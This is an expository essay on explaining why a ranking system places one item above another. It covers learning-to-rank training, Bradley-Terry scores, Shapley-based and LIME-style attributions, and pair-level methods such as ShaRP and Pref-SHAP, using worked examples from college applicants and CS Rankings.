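# Explaining why an AI system ranks one item above another

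## Rankings, scores and the question "why A above B?"

A ranker takes a set of items, often with a query, and returns them in order. Search engines rank web pages, hiring tools rank applicants, and recommender systems rank films and products. Chatbot training relies on models that score one candidate answer above another. People who see a ranking tend to ask why A came above B. Computer scientists have developed many methods for explaining the output of machine-learning models, but they designed most of them for classification, where a model labels one input at a time. These methods only partly answer "why A above B?" because the question concerns a relation between two items.

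### From scores to an order

Most rankers work in two steps. A scoring function gives every item a number, and the system then sorts the items by that number. Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *ShaRP*, illustrate this with eight invented college applicants, each of whom has a mark for school grades, for the SAT (a standardised American admissions test) and for an essay. The college computes

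score = 0.4 × grades + 0.4 × SAT + 0.2 × essay

and interviews the first four.

| Place | Applicant | Grades | SAT | Essay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Cal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | Dia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | Eli | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | Fay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Kat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 7 | Leo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 8 | Osi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

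Dia's score is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.4 and Eli's is 4.2, so Dia stands above Eli. (Eli and Fay tie, which means that only a tie-break gives Eli the interview.)

A person wrote the formula in this example, but search companies now mostly obtain the scoring function through learning to rank, which means training a model on examples of good orderings. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes the data that Yahoo released for a public contest in 2010, which included about 36,000 queries, 883,000 documents and 700 features. A feature might be the number of query words in a page's title or the share of users who clicked on the page. Professional editors graded each document's relevance to its query from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect).

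Training then searches for a scoring function whose order agrees with the grades. Chapelle and Chang divide the methods by what the training penalises:

- Pointwise training takes one document at a time and penalises the gap between the model's output and the document's grade.
- Pairwise training takes two documents that belong to the same query but have different grades, and penalises the model when the better one fails to score higher.
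- Listwise training computes one penalty from all the scores for a query together.

Pointwise and pairwise training effectively turn ranking into classification of individual items or pairs of items. *Learning to Rank in Generative Retrieval* (2023) notes that both methods therefore ignore the group structure of the list.

The names "pointwise", "pairwise" and "listwise" describe how a ranker is trained and can mislead readers about how the finished ranker works. In Chapelle and Chang's account, all three methods produce a function that scores one document at a time. So even a ranker trained only on pairs stores no comparison of A with B. It scores each document separately, and the documents are then sorted by score.

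### Scores as bets on pairs

Pairwise training needs a rule that turns two scores into a statement about a pair, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e^s, where the score s can be any number, and divide top and bottom by e^s(A). The result is

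P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred to B is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A leads by one point and 0.88 if A leads by two. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the preferences people expressed. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes RankNet, a search ranker that works this way, with an extra constant that sets how steeply the probability rises. Reward models, which are trained on people's preferences between AI answers, use the same formula, and developers use their scores to train other models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry version as the most common type of reward model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still does.

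The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking. The question "Why did this answer score 3.1?" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a point of comparison, as in "Why did it score 0.8 more than the other one?"

A scoring function also cannot represent circular preferences. Burges mentions a confused judge who puts the first page above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first. No three scores can reproduce those preferences, so a ranker trained on them must order at least one pair differently from the judge. It does so partly because the model gives each page a single score, whatever the two pages contain.

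### What sorting changes

Only one item can hold each place in a ranking, so an item's place depends on the other items, whereas a classifier can label each loan application without regard to the rest. If a ninth applicant with a score of 4.5 joined the table, Dia would drop to fourth and Eli would lose the interview, though neither file had changed. A full explanation of Eli's place therefore has to mention the other applicants.

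The second difference is that a score can change without changing the rank. Suppose Dia's essay mark rises from 4 to 5. Dia's score goes from 4.4 to 4.6, level with Bob and Cal, and if the tie-break keeps those two in front, as Pliatsika and colleagues assume, Dia stays third. A method that measures effects on the score will credit the better essay with 0.2 points, even though it had no effect on Dia's rank. Pliatsika and colleagues conclude that any method built on score changes can explain rank changes only partially, and I think this example is enough to show that.

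Measures of ranking quality move in the same steps. Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, observe that these measures depend on the scores only through the sorted order, so a small change in a score usually does nothing and occasionally causes a jump. The best-known example is NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, which rewards a ranker for placing relevant items near the top. It starts from the sum

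DCG = Σ (2^grade(i) − 1) / log(1 + i)

over the positions i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, down to some cut-off such as the tenth result. Dividing by the largest DCG that any order of the same documents could reach gives NDCG, which is 1 for an ideal order. For a list of two pages with grades 4 and 3, putting the worse page first lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.85.

Kendall's tau compares two orderings directly, so it needs no grades. It is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Eight items form 28 pairs, so if two orderings of them are identical except for one swap of neighbours, tau is (27 − 1) / 28, or about 0.93, whether the swap is at the top or the bottom.

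NDCG depends heavily on where in the list the wrongly ordered pairs are. Burges illustrates this with a results list that has 13 pairs in the wrong order. Moving the top page, which is relevant, down three places and the lowest relevant page up five reduces the number of wrong pairs to 11. But a searcher who looks only at the first few results is worse off, and NDCG falls. LambdaRank, the successor to RankNet, addresses this by weighting each training pair by the change in NDCG that swapping its two members would cause.

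### Fact and foil

Philosophers have long studied questions of the form "why this rather than that?" Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, takes two terms for such questions from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind. In "why A above B?" the fact is A ranked above B, and the foil is B ranked above A.

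The same fact can need different explanations depending on the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty." This explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose it over tea, since thirst would also have been a reason to drink tea.

Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. If Johnson took steroids and Christie did not, that explains why Johnson rather than Christie won the race. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, applies the idea to a program that labels a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers and wings all support the label, but they don't explain why the program chose crow rather than magpie, because magpies have them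 too. Similarly, in the applicant table, Dia's 5 for grades contributed a lot to Dia's score but doesn't explain why Dia ranks above Fay, who also has a 5. Their SAT marks are also equal, so the explanation must be the essay.

David Lewis had proposed a looser condition, that an explanation cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. His example was a visit to Monash University, which he explained by Monash's invitation. Lipton objects that this invitation would pass the test even if Oxford had sent one too, and then it would not explain the choice of Monash over Oxford. Applied to rankings, Lewis's condition would allow Dia's grades as a reason Dia ranks above Fay, since Dia's grades could never have been a cause of Fay's success. Lipton's condition rules them out, which seems right.

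Another proposal is to explain the fact alone and then add that the fact excluded the foil. Lipton objects that this explanation would work equally well for every incompatible foil. But someone who asks why Dia is above Fay and then why Dia is above Osi expects two different answers.

Lipton's account suits rankings rather well. He concedes that it works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, and in a ranking A and B both exist, with features that anyone can compare. But he leaves open what to do when some differences favor A and others favor B, which happens all the time in rankings. Dia has better grades and a better essay, while Eli has a better SAT score. Listing these differences does not show how much each one counted, and Lipton's account supplies no weights.

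Some researchers dispute that every explanation has a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people often ask plain "why?" questions out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. This matters little for "why A above B?", where the questioner names the foil, but more for "why is Dia third?", which could mean third rather than first, or third rather than left out of the interviews. Singh and Anand (2016), in *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data*, list three questions that a ranker's users might ask: why one item of a pair is above the other, why an item is ranked where it is relative to the rest, and why the top results are better than everything below them.

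*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) similarly divides explanations into pointwise, pairwise and listwise ones. Those words also name ways of training, so the terms score explanation, pair explanation and list explanation are clearer. The type of explanation is independent of the training method. For example, one can ask for a pair explanation of a ranker trained pointwise.

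### Dividing an outcome among features

The most common way to supply the missing weights is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in an outcome. Much of this work rests on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Let v(S) be what a group S would earn on its own, with v = 0 for the empty group. The Shapley value of player i among n players is

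φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. The last bracket is what i adds on joining S. The factor in front is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, so φ(i) is the player's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

Two players, for example, might earn 1 and 2 alone and 5 together. The first player adds 1 when arriving first and 5 − 2 = 3 when arriving second, so their average share is 2. The second player adds 2 when arriving first and 5 − 1 = 4 when arriving second, so their average share is 3. The two shares add up to the 5 they earn together.

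Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's shares add up too.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three, because its version of efficiency already covers the dummy player.

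To explain a model, researchers treat the features as players and some number that the model produces as the proceeds. They must then make two choices that the axioms do not settle. They first choose the value function, which is the number to divide. For a ranker it could be an item's score, its rank, or whether it reached the top four, and these can give different answers, as in the example of Dia's essay. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley attributions, divides a model's prediction, which for a ranker means the score. Researchers must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent, since a scoring function needs a value for every feature. Pliatsika and colleagues describe the main options, which are to draw the missing values from other items in the data or to copy them from one fixed item, the baseline.

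LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single input. The program makes many altered copies of the input, such as a document with some words deleted, and records the complicated model's output for each. It then fits something like a short weighted sum to the results, counting the closest copies most. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation. They describe the complicated model near that input and may be wrong elsewhere.

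Both methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after training. Saha and colleagues contrast such methods with models that people regard as explainable in themselves, such as small decision trees, weighted sums of a few features, and BM25, a traditional formula for matching documents to queries.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Fidelity, one of two standards for judging it, is how well the explanation reproduces the ranker's outputs. Singh and Anand measured fidelity by training a ranker made of decision trees to imitate a black-box ranker. When the original had been trained on pairs and the imitation used all the original features, the imitation reached a Kendall's tau of 0.87 after only 100 queries. When they restricted the imitation to 24 features that a person could readily understand, tau never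 rose above 0.46. The restricted imitation still put about as many relevant pages in its first ten results as the original did, even though it reproduced the original's order poorly.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, and high fidelity does not guarantee it. If the applicants in the table are sorted by essay alone, with ties broken the same way, the first four come out exactly as before. "The college ranks by essay" therefore has perfect fidelity for the interview list, even though the college's formula gives the essay only a fifth of the weight. Pliatsika and colleagues use this example to show that a feature's weight is a poor measure of its influence on the order, which is a reasonable point, since the essay accounts for much of the separation among these eight people. But "the college ranks by essay" can be correct about what separates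 these applicants and still be false as a description of the formula.

Many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Singh and Anand call an imitation "faithful" when its rankings resemble the original's, which is fidelity in the sense used here. Miller draws a related distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification gives reasons why the decision was good, and those reasons need not have played any part in making it.

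Researchers disagree about what should count as an answer to "why A above B?" Some explain each item's score and leave the comparison to the reader, while others explain the order of the pair directly or explain the whole list. Others look for a small change to the input that would have put B above A. If the ranker is a language model, one can also ask it for its reasons. Critics of all these methods would prefer rankers simple enough to understand directly, while other researchers try to trace the computation inside the neural networks already in use. The choice among these approaches depends largely on whether the explanations match what the ranker computes and whether they help the people who receive them.

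## Explaining each score and comparing the two

If a ranker sorts items by a score s, it places A above B because s(A) is greater than s(B). One way to explain the ranking is to explain each score and compare the two explanations. Singh and Anand (2018) observe in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling* that most rankers score documents one at a time. Methods that explain a single output, such as SHAP and LIME, therefore apply to most rankers with little change.

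### Subtracting two attributions

By the efficiency axiom, an item's Shapley attributions add up to its score minus the average score of the baseline items. This average is the same for A and B, so subtracting B's attributions from A's feature by feature cancels it, and the differences add up to exactly s(A) − s(B).

In a weighted sum, each feature adds the same amount to the score regardless of which features were added before it, so its Shapley value is its weight times the item's value minus the average value. The eight college applicants average 4.25 for grades, 4.25 for the SAT and 3.5 for the essay, and their average score is 4.1. Dia's grades contribute 0.4 × (5 − 4.25) = 0.3, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

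| | Grades | SAT | Essay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dia | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Eli | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Dia minus Eli | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Dia's better grades and Eli's better SAT score cancel out, and the essay puts Dia ahead by 0.2. These differences supply the weights that Lipton's account of contrastive explanation does not specify. Subtraction also meets his requirement that an explanation cite a difference between the two cases. For example, when Dia is compared with Fay, every entry except the essay's is zero.

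For a weighted sum, the averages cancel in each entry as well as in the total. The grades entry is 0.4 × (5 − 4) whatever the average is, so any baseline works as long as both items share it. It is easy to give them different baselines by accident. The exact computation that Pliatsika and colleagues use compares each item with all the others but not with itself, so Dia and Eli get slightly different reference groups. The differences between their entries would then add up to about 0.23 instead of 0.2. With hundreds of items, the discrepancy is negligible.

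Explaining scores also takes less work than explaining each pair separately, because an item's attribution can be reused in every comparison involving that item. For example, 189 attributions cover all 17,766 pairs in a list of 189 items.

Search researchers already do something similar with traditional ranking formulas. Saha and colleagues describe I-REX, an interactive tool with a command for comparing two documents. It shows which query words each document contains, how often they occur, and how much they contribute to the document's score. A neural ranker doesn't provide such a list of contributions, so researchers turned to LIME and SHAP to estimate one.

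### LIME for search results

LIME needs the model's output for every altered copy of the input. For a classifier that output is the probability of a class, but a ranker's score is not a probability, and nothing in it marks where "relevant" begins. Singh and Anand (2018), in *EXS*, describe a search system that gets around this by using the other results as a yardstick. When a user asks about one document in a list of k results, the program makes 2,000 copies of it with random words deleted. The ranker scores each copy, and one of three rules converts the score into a probability of relevance:

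- Top-k binary: the probability is 1 if the copy scores higher than the k-th result, and 0 otherwise.
- Score based: the probability is the copy's score divided by the top result's score, up to a maximum of 1.
- Rank based: the probability is 0 if the copy scores no higher than the k-th result. Otherwise it is 1 − r/k, where r is the place the copy would take.

EXS then fits a linear model with one weight per word and shows the weights as a bar chart.

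Each rule distorts the ranking somewhat. Top-k binary records only whether a copy makes the top k, and the rank-based rule treats all copies below the top k alike. The score-based rule depends on where the scale starts. A copy that scores 2 against a top result of 4 gets a probability of 0.5, but adding 100 to every score would raise that probability to 0.98 without changing the ranking. Singh and Anand had faced the same problem when they trained their imitation ranker. They gave the first five places the highest grade, the next five the second highest, and so on, which erased the order within each group of five.

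To explain why A is above B, EXS sets k to B's rank, which makes B's score the threshold. The weights then show which words keep A above B. Singh and Anand demonstrate this on Associated Press reports ranked for the query "Rail Strikes" by DRMM, a neural ranker that uses counts of how closely a document's words match the query's. In one pair, the words "railway" and "union" were the reason one report ranked above the other.

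B affects this explanation only through its score or place, although it looks like an explanation of the pair. If B also contained "railway" and "union", EXS could still cite them as reasons for A's lead, because deleting them from A would still drop A below the threshold. Lipton's objection to the Monash invitation applies here too: a reason that A and B share cannot explain why A ranks above B. The score-based rule is worse because its formula does not include k, so choosing a different B would leave the explanation unchanged.

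Verma and Ganguly (2019), in *LIRME*, adapted LIME without the detour through classes. Their method also makes altered copies of a document by keeping only some of its words, but it fits the simple model directly to the ranker's scores, as *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022) notes. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) writes out a version for rankers that use numerical features. It chooses the simple model g that minimises

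Σ k(d′) × (g(d′) − s(d′))² + α|Θ|, where k(d′) = exp(−distance² / h).

The sum runs over the altered copies d′. The squared term penalises the difference between g and the ranker's score. k makes copies closer to the original count more, and h sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The last term penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero and keeps the explanation short.

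The differences between LIRME's weights for A and B need not add up to s(A) − s(B), even though the weights are in units of score. LIRME fits a separate model around each document, and such models normally include their own constant. The two constants can differ, and the fits are approximate. Part of A's lead may therefore be in the constants and not be credited to any word.

In their paper on *ir_explain*, a software library for explaining search results, Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) still name EXS and LIRME as representative methods for explaining single documents. Small edits to a document can greatly change the explanations from both methods, which is a problem for any comparison.

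### What counts as a blank document?

Shapley values leave no stray constants if A and B share a baseline, but someone has to choose that baseline. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, examined how much the choice matters for neural rankers. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by comparing the activity inside a network for the real input with its activity for a reference input, and tracing the difference back to individual words. For pictures the usual reference is a plain black image. A document has no obvious equivalent, so they tried five:

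- tokens from outside the ranker's vocabulary
- very common words
- words that a statistical model of the top 1,000 results considered unlikely
- a random document from outside the top 1,000
- a document from the bottom of the top 1,000

They kept the query the same and explained the top three results for 50 difficult queries, using DRMM and two other neural rankers. For most pairs of baselines, the explanations shared less than half their words. One result for the query "cult lifestyles" was about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. With out-of-vocabulary tokens as the baseline, the top ten words for this result began "cult", "followers", "black", "fraternities". With a document from the bottom of the results as the baseline, the top ten began "cult", "numbers", "english", "college". The two lists shared only the word "cult".

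Fernando and colleagues then looked for the best baseline, using LIME's explanations as a stand-in for the truth. For DRMM, between 64% and 89% of LIME's ten strongest words appeared among DeepSHAP's top fifty, depending on the baseline. For another ranker, PACRR-DRMM, the range was 58% to 64%. No baseline was best for all three rankers. These figures measure agreement between the two methods, and either could be wrong where they disagree.

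This weakens the case for subtraction. The choice of baseline made no difference with a weighted sum, but in a neural ranker the effect of one word can depend on the others. If A and B use the same blank document as their baseline, the totals of their exact Shapley values still differ by s(A) − s(B), but the choice of blank document can change how much of that difference goes to each word. A user who wants to know which words put A ahead could get two different answers, both of which add up to s(A) − s(B).

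Word-by-word explanations are also awkward to subtract because A and B contain different words. If "walkouts" occurs only in A, B has no matching value to subtract. One way to avoid this problem is to explain scores through quantities that every document has. In *The Curious Case of IR Explainability*, Sen, Ganguly and colleagues use three: how often a term occurs in the document, how often it occurs in the whole collection, and how long the document is.

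### When score and rank have different causes

The main objection to score explanations is that people usually see places rather than scores, and a feature can affect the score without affecting the place, as Dia's improved essay did. This objection would hold even if every attribution were exact. Pliatsika and colleagues studied the problem in CS Rankings, which ranks 189 American computer science departments by faculty publications in four areas. Its score is a geometric mean, so it multiplies the areas together instead of adding them, with exponents of 12 for systems, 7 for interdisciplinary work, 5 for AI and 3 for theory.

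For each department they computed two sets of Shapley values, one that divides the score and one that divides the rank. Texas A&M is 34th with a score of 3.941. Interdisciplinary work contributes most to that score, followed by AI and systems, while theory lowers it. Systems contributes most to the rank, at 20.8 places, followed by AI at 19.5, interdisciplinary work at 18.7 and theory at 2.0. Together they put Texas A&M about 61 places above the middle of the table.

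The score and rank attributions differ because of how the scores are distributed. The scores range from 18.36 down to 1.03, with an average of 2.72. A Shapley attribution divides up an item's distance from the average, and a few very high scores raise the average so much that more than 70% of departments fall below it. From about 61st place down, all four areas count against a department's score, even though 61st place is in the top third. In the rank attributions, this starts only at about 131st place.

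Texas A&M is a weaker example than it first appears. Its three leading areas are within about two places of one another in the rank attributions, so systems is only narrowly ahead. Texas A&M is also in the top fifth of the table, where the same areas matter most, on average, in both the score and rank attributions. Across all their datasets, Pliatsika and colleagues found that the two kinds of attribution tended to be similar. Their results suggest that the choice of explanation method matters more than the choice between score and rank.

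The lower part of the table provides better evidence for the objection. The score attributions there become so small and so alike that the departments in 92nd and 183rd place get much the same explanation, so a reader would learn very little about why they are 91 places apart.

Pliatsika and colleagues also conclude that Texas A&M should concentrate on systems if it wants to rank higher, and on interdisciplinary work and AI if it wants a higher score. This doesn't follow from the attributions, which measure what the department's present publications contribute compared with those of other departments. Its next few papers could have quite a different effect.

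### When the score is enough

A defender of score explanations can reply that most of these objections apply to the question "why is this department 34th?" A question about a pair doesn't depend on any other item. Ties aside, A ranks above B exactly when s(A) − s(B) is positive, and subtracting B's score explanation from A's divides that difference among the features. For an additive ranker such as the college's formula, the division is exact and takes one multiplication per feature.

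For other rankers, explaining a score can also be much faster than explaining a rank, because finding a rank requires comparing each altered item with the rest of the list. For a table of 1,397 universities, Pliatsika and colleagues needed 0.011 seconds per university to explain the score and 0.423 seconds to explain the rank. The difference in time disappears when the model itself is slow. For a ranker built from many decision trees, with ten features and 3,546 people to rank, each type of explanation took about 1,960 seconds per person.

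Sometimes people need to know the gap in score. More than 130 departments in CS Rankings score between 1.03 and 2.72, so a trivial difference in publications can move a department many places. A rank explanation makes those places look like a substantial achievement, while the tiny score attributions correctly show that the departments differ little. The score also matters when a college offers a scholarship to everyone who scores above 4.3, and in reward models, where the size of the gap determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other.

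If only the order matters, though, subtraction credits too many differences. Bob leads Osi by 1.6 points, of which 0.4 come from grades, 0.8 from the SAT and 0.4 from the essay. Bob would stay ahead if any one of these differences disappeared, so none is necessary for the order, yet each gets a share of the lead. Pliatsika and colleagues' own method for pairs instead divides a difference in rank, using B as the baseline for A.

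## Explaining the pair directly

Subtraction compares A and B through a third item, average or blank, that the questioner never mentioned. Some researchers instead apply Shapley's formula to the comparison itself. Pliatsika and colleagues do this for rankers that compute a score. In *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022) do it without assuming that a score exists.

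### Mixing two departments

Pliatsika and colleagues point out that when a question is about a pair, one item can serve as the baseline for the other. To explain why A ranks above B, they treat a feature of A as absent by giving it B's value. The ranker then evaluates hybrids that take some features from A and the rest from B.

Their example comes from CS Rankings, where Georgia Tech is fifth and Stanford sixth. The scores below follow from the ranking's published formula.

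| | AI | Systems | Theory | Interdisciplinary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | 28.5 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 10.487 |
| Stanford | 36.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.355 |
| Georgia Tech with Stanford's AI and systems | 36.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 9.333 |

Four features give 16 combinations, including the two real departments. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of switching it from Stanford's value to Georgia Tech's, over all possible orders of switching the four. Georgia Tech leads Stanford only in systems, and Pliatsika and colleagues find that systems improves its rank by about five places. The other three areas lower its rank.

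Five places is a surprising figure for two neighbours, and it arises because the method ranks each hybrid within the full list of departments. The hybrid in the table scores lower than both Stanford and Michigan, the seventh department. So when the method uses rank, its explanation of a pair also depends on other departments. The method also allows the score to be used as the value function, which avoids this problem.

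### Half the difference or all of it?

The contributions should add up to the whole rank difference between the two departments. Pliatsika and colleagues write that they add up to half of it. Under the efficiency axiom, the contributions must sum to the outcome when Georgia Tech has all its own features minus the outcome when it has none of them. With none of them, Georgia Tech is a copy of Stanford, so this sum is the full difference between the two.

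The half comes from a step in their derivation that subtracts the average outcome of the two items, (f(A) + f(B)) / 2. That would be correct if the missing values came from A and B equally often, but their algorithm draws them only from B.

The score version confirms this. Applying the method to the published formula gives +1.71 for systems, −0.76 for theory, −0.49 for AI and −0.33 for interdisciplinary work. These sum to 0.13, the whole gap between 10.487 and 10.355.

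Ranks add a complication because the algorithm takes Georgia Tech out of the list before it inserts a hybrid. The copy of Stanford then ties with the real Stanford for fifth and sixth place. If the program places both at 5.5, the contributions add up to half a place, which happens to be half the difference between fifth and sixth. But for departments in fifth and 34th place, the same rule makes the contributions add up to 28.5 of the 29 places between them, rather than the 14.5 implied by the claim.

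The mistake doesn't affect the main conclusion, since halving every contribution would change neither the signs nor the proportions. It matters to readers who want to know how many places a feature accounts for, because they would double numbers that are already complete. The paper's fidelity test could not have caught the mistake, because for pairs it checks only whether the explanation puts the two items in the right order.

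### Where the pair method and subtraction disagree

The pair method and subtraction give the same answer when the score is a sum with a separate term for each feature, as in the college's formula. They can differ when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, if the score is s = x1 × x2, then A = (2, 3) scores 6 and B = (1, 1) scores 1.

The two hybrids are (2, 1), which scores 2, and (1, 3), which scores 3. Starting from B, switching x1 first adds 1, and switching it second adds 6 − 3 = 3, so x1 contributes 2 on average. Switching x2 first adds 2, and switching it second adds 6 − 2 = 4, so x2 contributes 3 on average.

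If we now explain each score separately with a baseline of (0, 0), the product is zero until both features are present, so the two features always share the score equally. A's features get 3 each and B's get 0.5 each. Subtracting B's values from A's gives 2.5 for each feature.

| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair method | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Subtraction, zero baseline | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Both divisions add up to the full lead of 5, and both follow from Shapley's axioms. But the pair method gives more credit to x2, where A's advantage over B is larger, while subtraction with a zero baseline would split any lead in half, whatever the two items' values.

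The contrast is sharper if B is (1, 3), so that A and B have the same x2. Subtraction still gives x2 half of A's lead, 1.5 points out of 3. The pair method gives it zero, because switching between two equal values changes nothing. So when the ranker is not a weighted sum, subtraction can credit a feature that A and B share, which Lipton's condition rules out. The pair method never credits a shared feature, and this seems the best argument for explaining pairs directly.

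The pair method is also fast for a single pair, because it mixes in only one reference item. Pliatsika and colleagues needed about 2.5 seconds per pair for the ranker built from many decision trees, compared with more than an hour for two exact score attributions. On a larger dataset from Texas, the shortcut of limiting combinations to three features saved no time, and the explanations then gave the right order for only about 80% of pairs.

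### Preferences without a score

The pair method still assumes that the ranker scores each item. Hu and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails because preferences can be circular, in which case no score exists to explain. If a judge always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices can do no better than give all three items the same score. Subtracting one score from another would then leave a difference of zero to explain, although the judge has a firm preference about every pair.

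Hu and colleagues therefore start from a preference function g(A, B), which takes both items at once. The probability that A beats B is sigmoid(g(A, B)). Swapping the items must reverse the sign, so g(B, A) = −g(A, B). This ensures that the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A add up to 1. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case g(A, B) = s(A) − s(B).

Their method, Pref-SHAP, applies Shapley's formula to g. For a set S of features, the value function is

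v(S) = the average of g(X, Y), given that X matches A, and Y matches B, on the features in S.

X and Y are items drawn from the data. Each feature is known for both items if it is in S and unknown for both otherwise. When S is empty, X and Y are two random items, and the average of g is zero because each pair is as likely as its reverse. So the contributions add up to g(A, B). Swapping A and B reverses the sign of every contribution, since whatever favors ranking A over B counts against ranking B over A.

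A simpler idea would be to join the features of A and B into one long input and run ordinary SHAP on g. Hu and colleagues give several reasons against this:

- Each feature gets two contributions, one for the left item and one for the right, and the two can differ merely because of which item came first.
- SHAP would sometimes hide a tennis player's height while keeping the opponent's height, and it is hard to say what the resulting number means.
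- The number of feature combinations is squared. With ten features it grows from 1,024 to more than a million.

Some facts, such as the surface of a tennis court, belong to the comparison and not to either item. Pref-SHAP handles these by adding a context u to the preference function, which becomes g(u, A, B). A second value function holds the two players fixed and averages over the unknown parts of the context. To explain the players' own features, a user can either fix the surface or average over all surfaces. A score that added the same amount to both players on clay could not represent the surface's effect on the comparison, because the amounts would cancel out.

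For rankers that do compute a score, Pref-SHAP gives the same result as subtracting two SHAP explanations, because if g(A, B) is s(A) − s(B), the value function also splits into a part for A and a part for B. In the product example it would return 2.5 and 2.5 if the unknown values were zero. It also doesn't guarantee zero credit for a feature on which A and B agree. The method from Pliatsika and colleagues solves a different problem, because it replaces the baseline, whereas Pref-SHAP, from Hu and colleagues, replaces the score.

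### Chameleons, Pokémon and tennis players

Hu and colleagues first tested Pref-SHAP on artificial data with a known rule. They created 1,000 items in three groups and staged 40,000 matches. One feature decided matches within a group, and three others decided matches between groups, one for each pair of groups. For any three items from different groups, the results of their matches are independent, so they form a cycle a quarter of the time, as coin tosses would.

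The within-group feature decided the most matches, and Pref-SHAP correctly ranked it first, giving the other three features similar weight. For matches between the first two groups, Pref-SHAP correctly identified the one feature that mattered. SHAP applied to a fitted score did neither. Joining the two items' features also failed, since it rated two between-group features above the within-group one.

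They then compared the preference function with a score model on real data. AUC, the accuracy measure in the table, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so random guessing gives 0.5. Rankability measures how closely the results resemble a perfect hierarchy, from 0 to 1.

| Data | Comparisons | Rankability | AUC, preference function | AUC, score model |
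|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial matches | 40,000 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Chameleon fights | 106 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Pokémon battles | 60,000 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Tennis matches | 95,359 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Clicks on a fashion website | 85,144 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The Pokémon result is the most convincing of the results on real data. In this game, water types have an advantage over fire types, so who wins depends on the pairing. In a set of matches among four types, Pref-SHAP identified fire and water as the types that mattered. It also found that speed matters, while SHAP on the score model missed both the types and speed.

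The other results are weaker. The chameleon data has only 106 fights, with about 11 left for testing, and the AUC varied by about 0.07 between runs. Pref-SHAP suggested that larger jaws are a disadvantage, which an earlier study of the same fights had not reported. The pattern held in six splits of the data, but those splits overlap heavily. In tennis, the preference function did only slightly better than guessing, so its finding that Novak Djokovic is weaker against shorter opponents reflects the model more than his actual play. The preference function also had the context of each match as input, which could account for its small lead over the score model in tennis and on the website.

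The low rankability figures do not prove that preferences are circular. Upsets and pairs of players who never met would lower this measure even if every player had a fixed level of skill.

### Do language models judge in circles?

Search engines that score each page cannot produce cycles. The argument for Pref-SHAP therefore matters most for systems that compare items two at a time. The most common of these is now a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The model judges each pair separately, so its verdicts can be inconsistent with one another.

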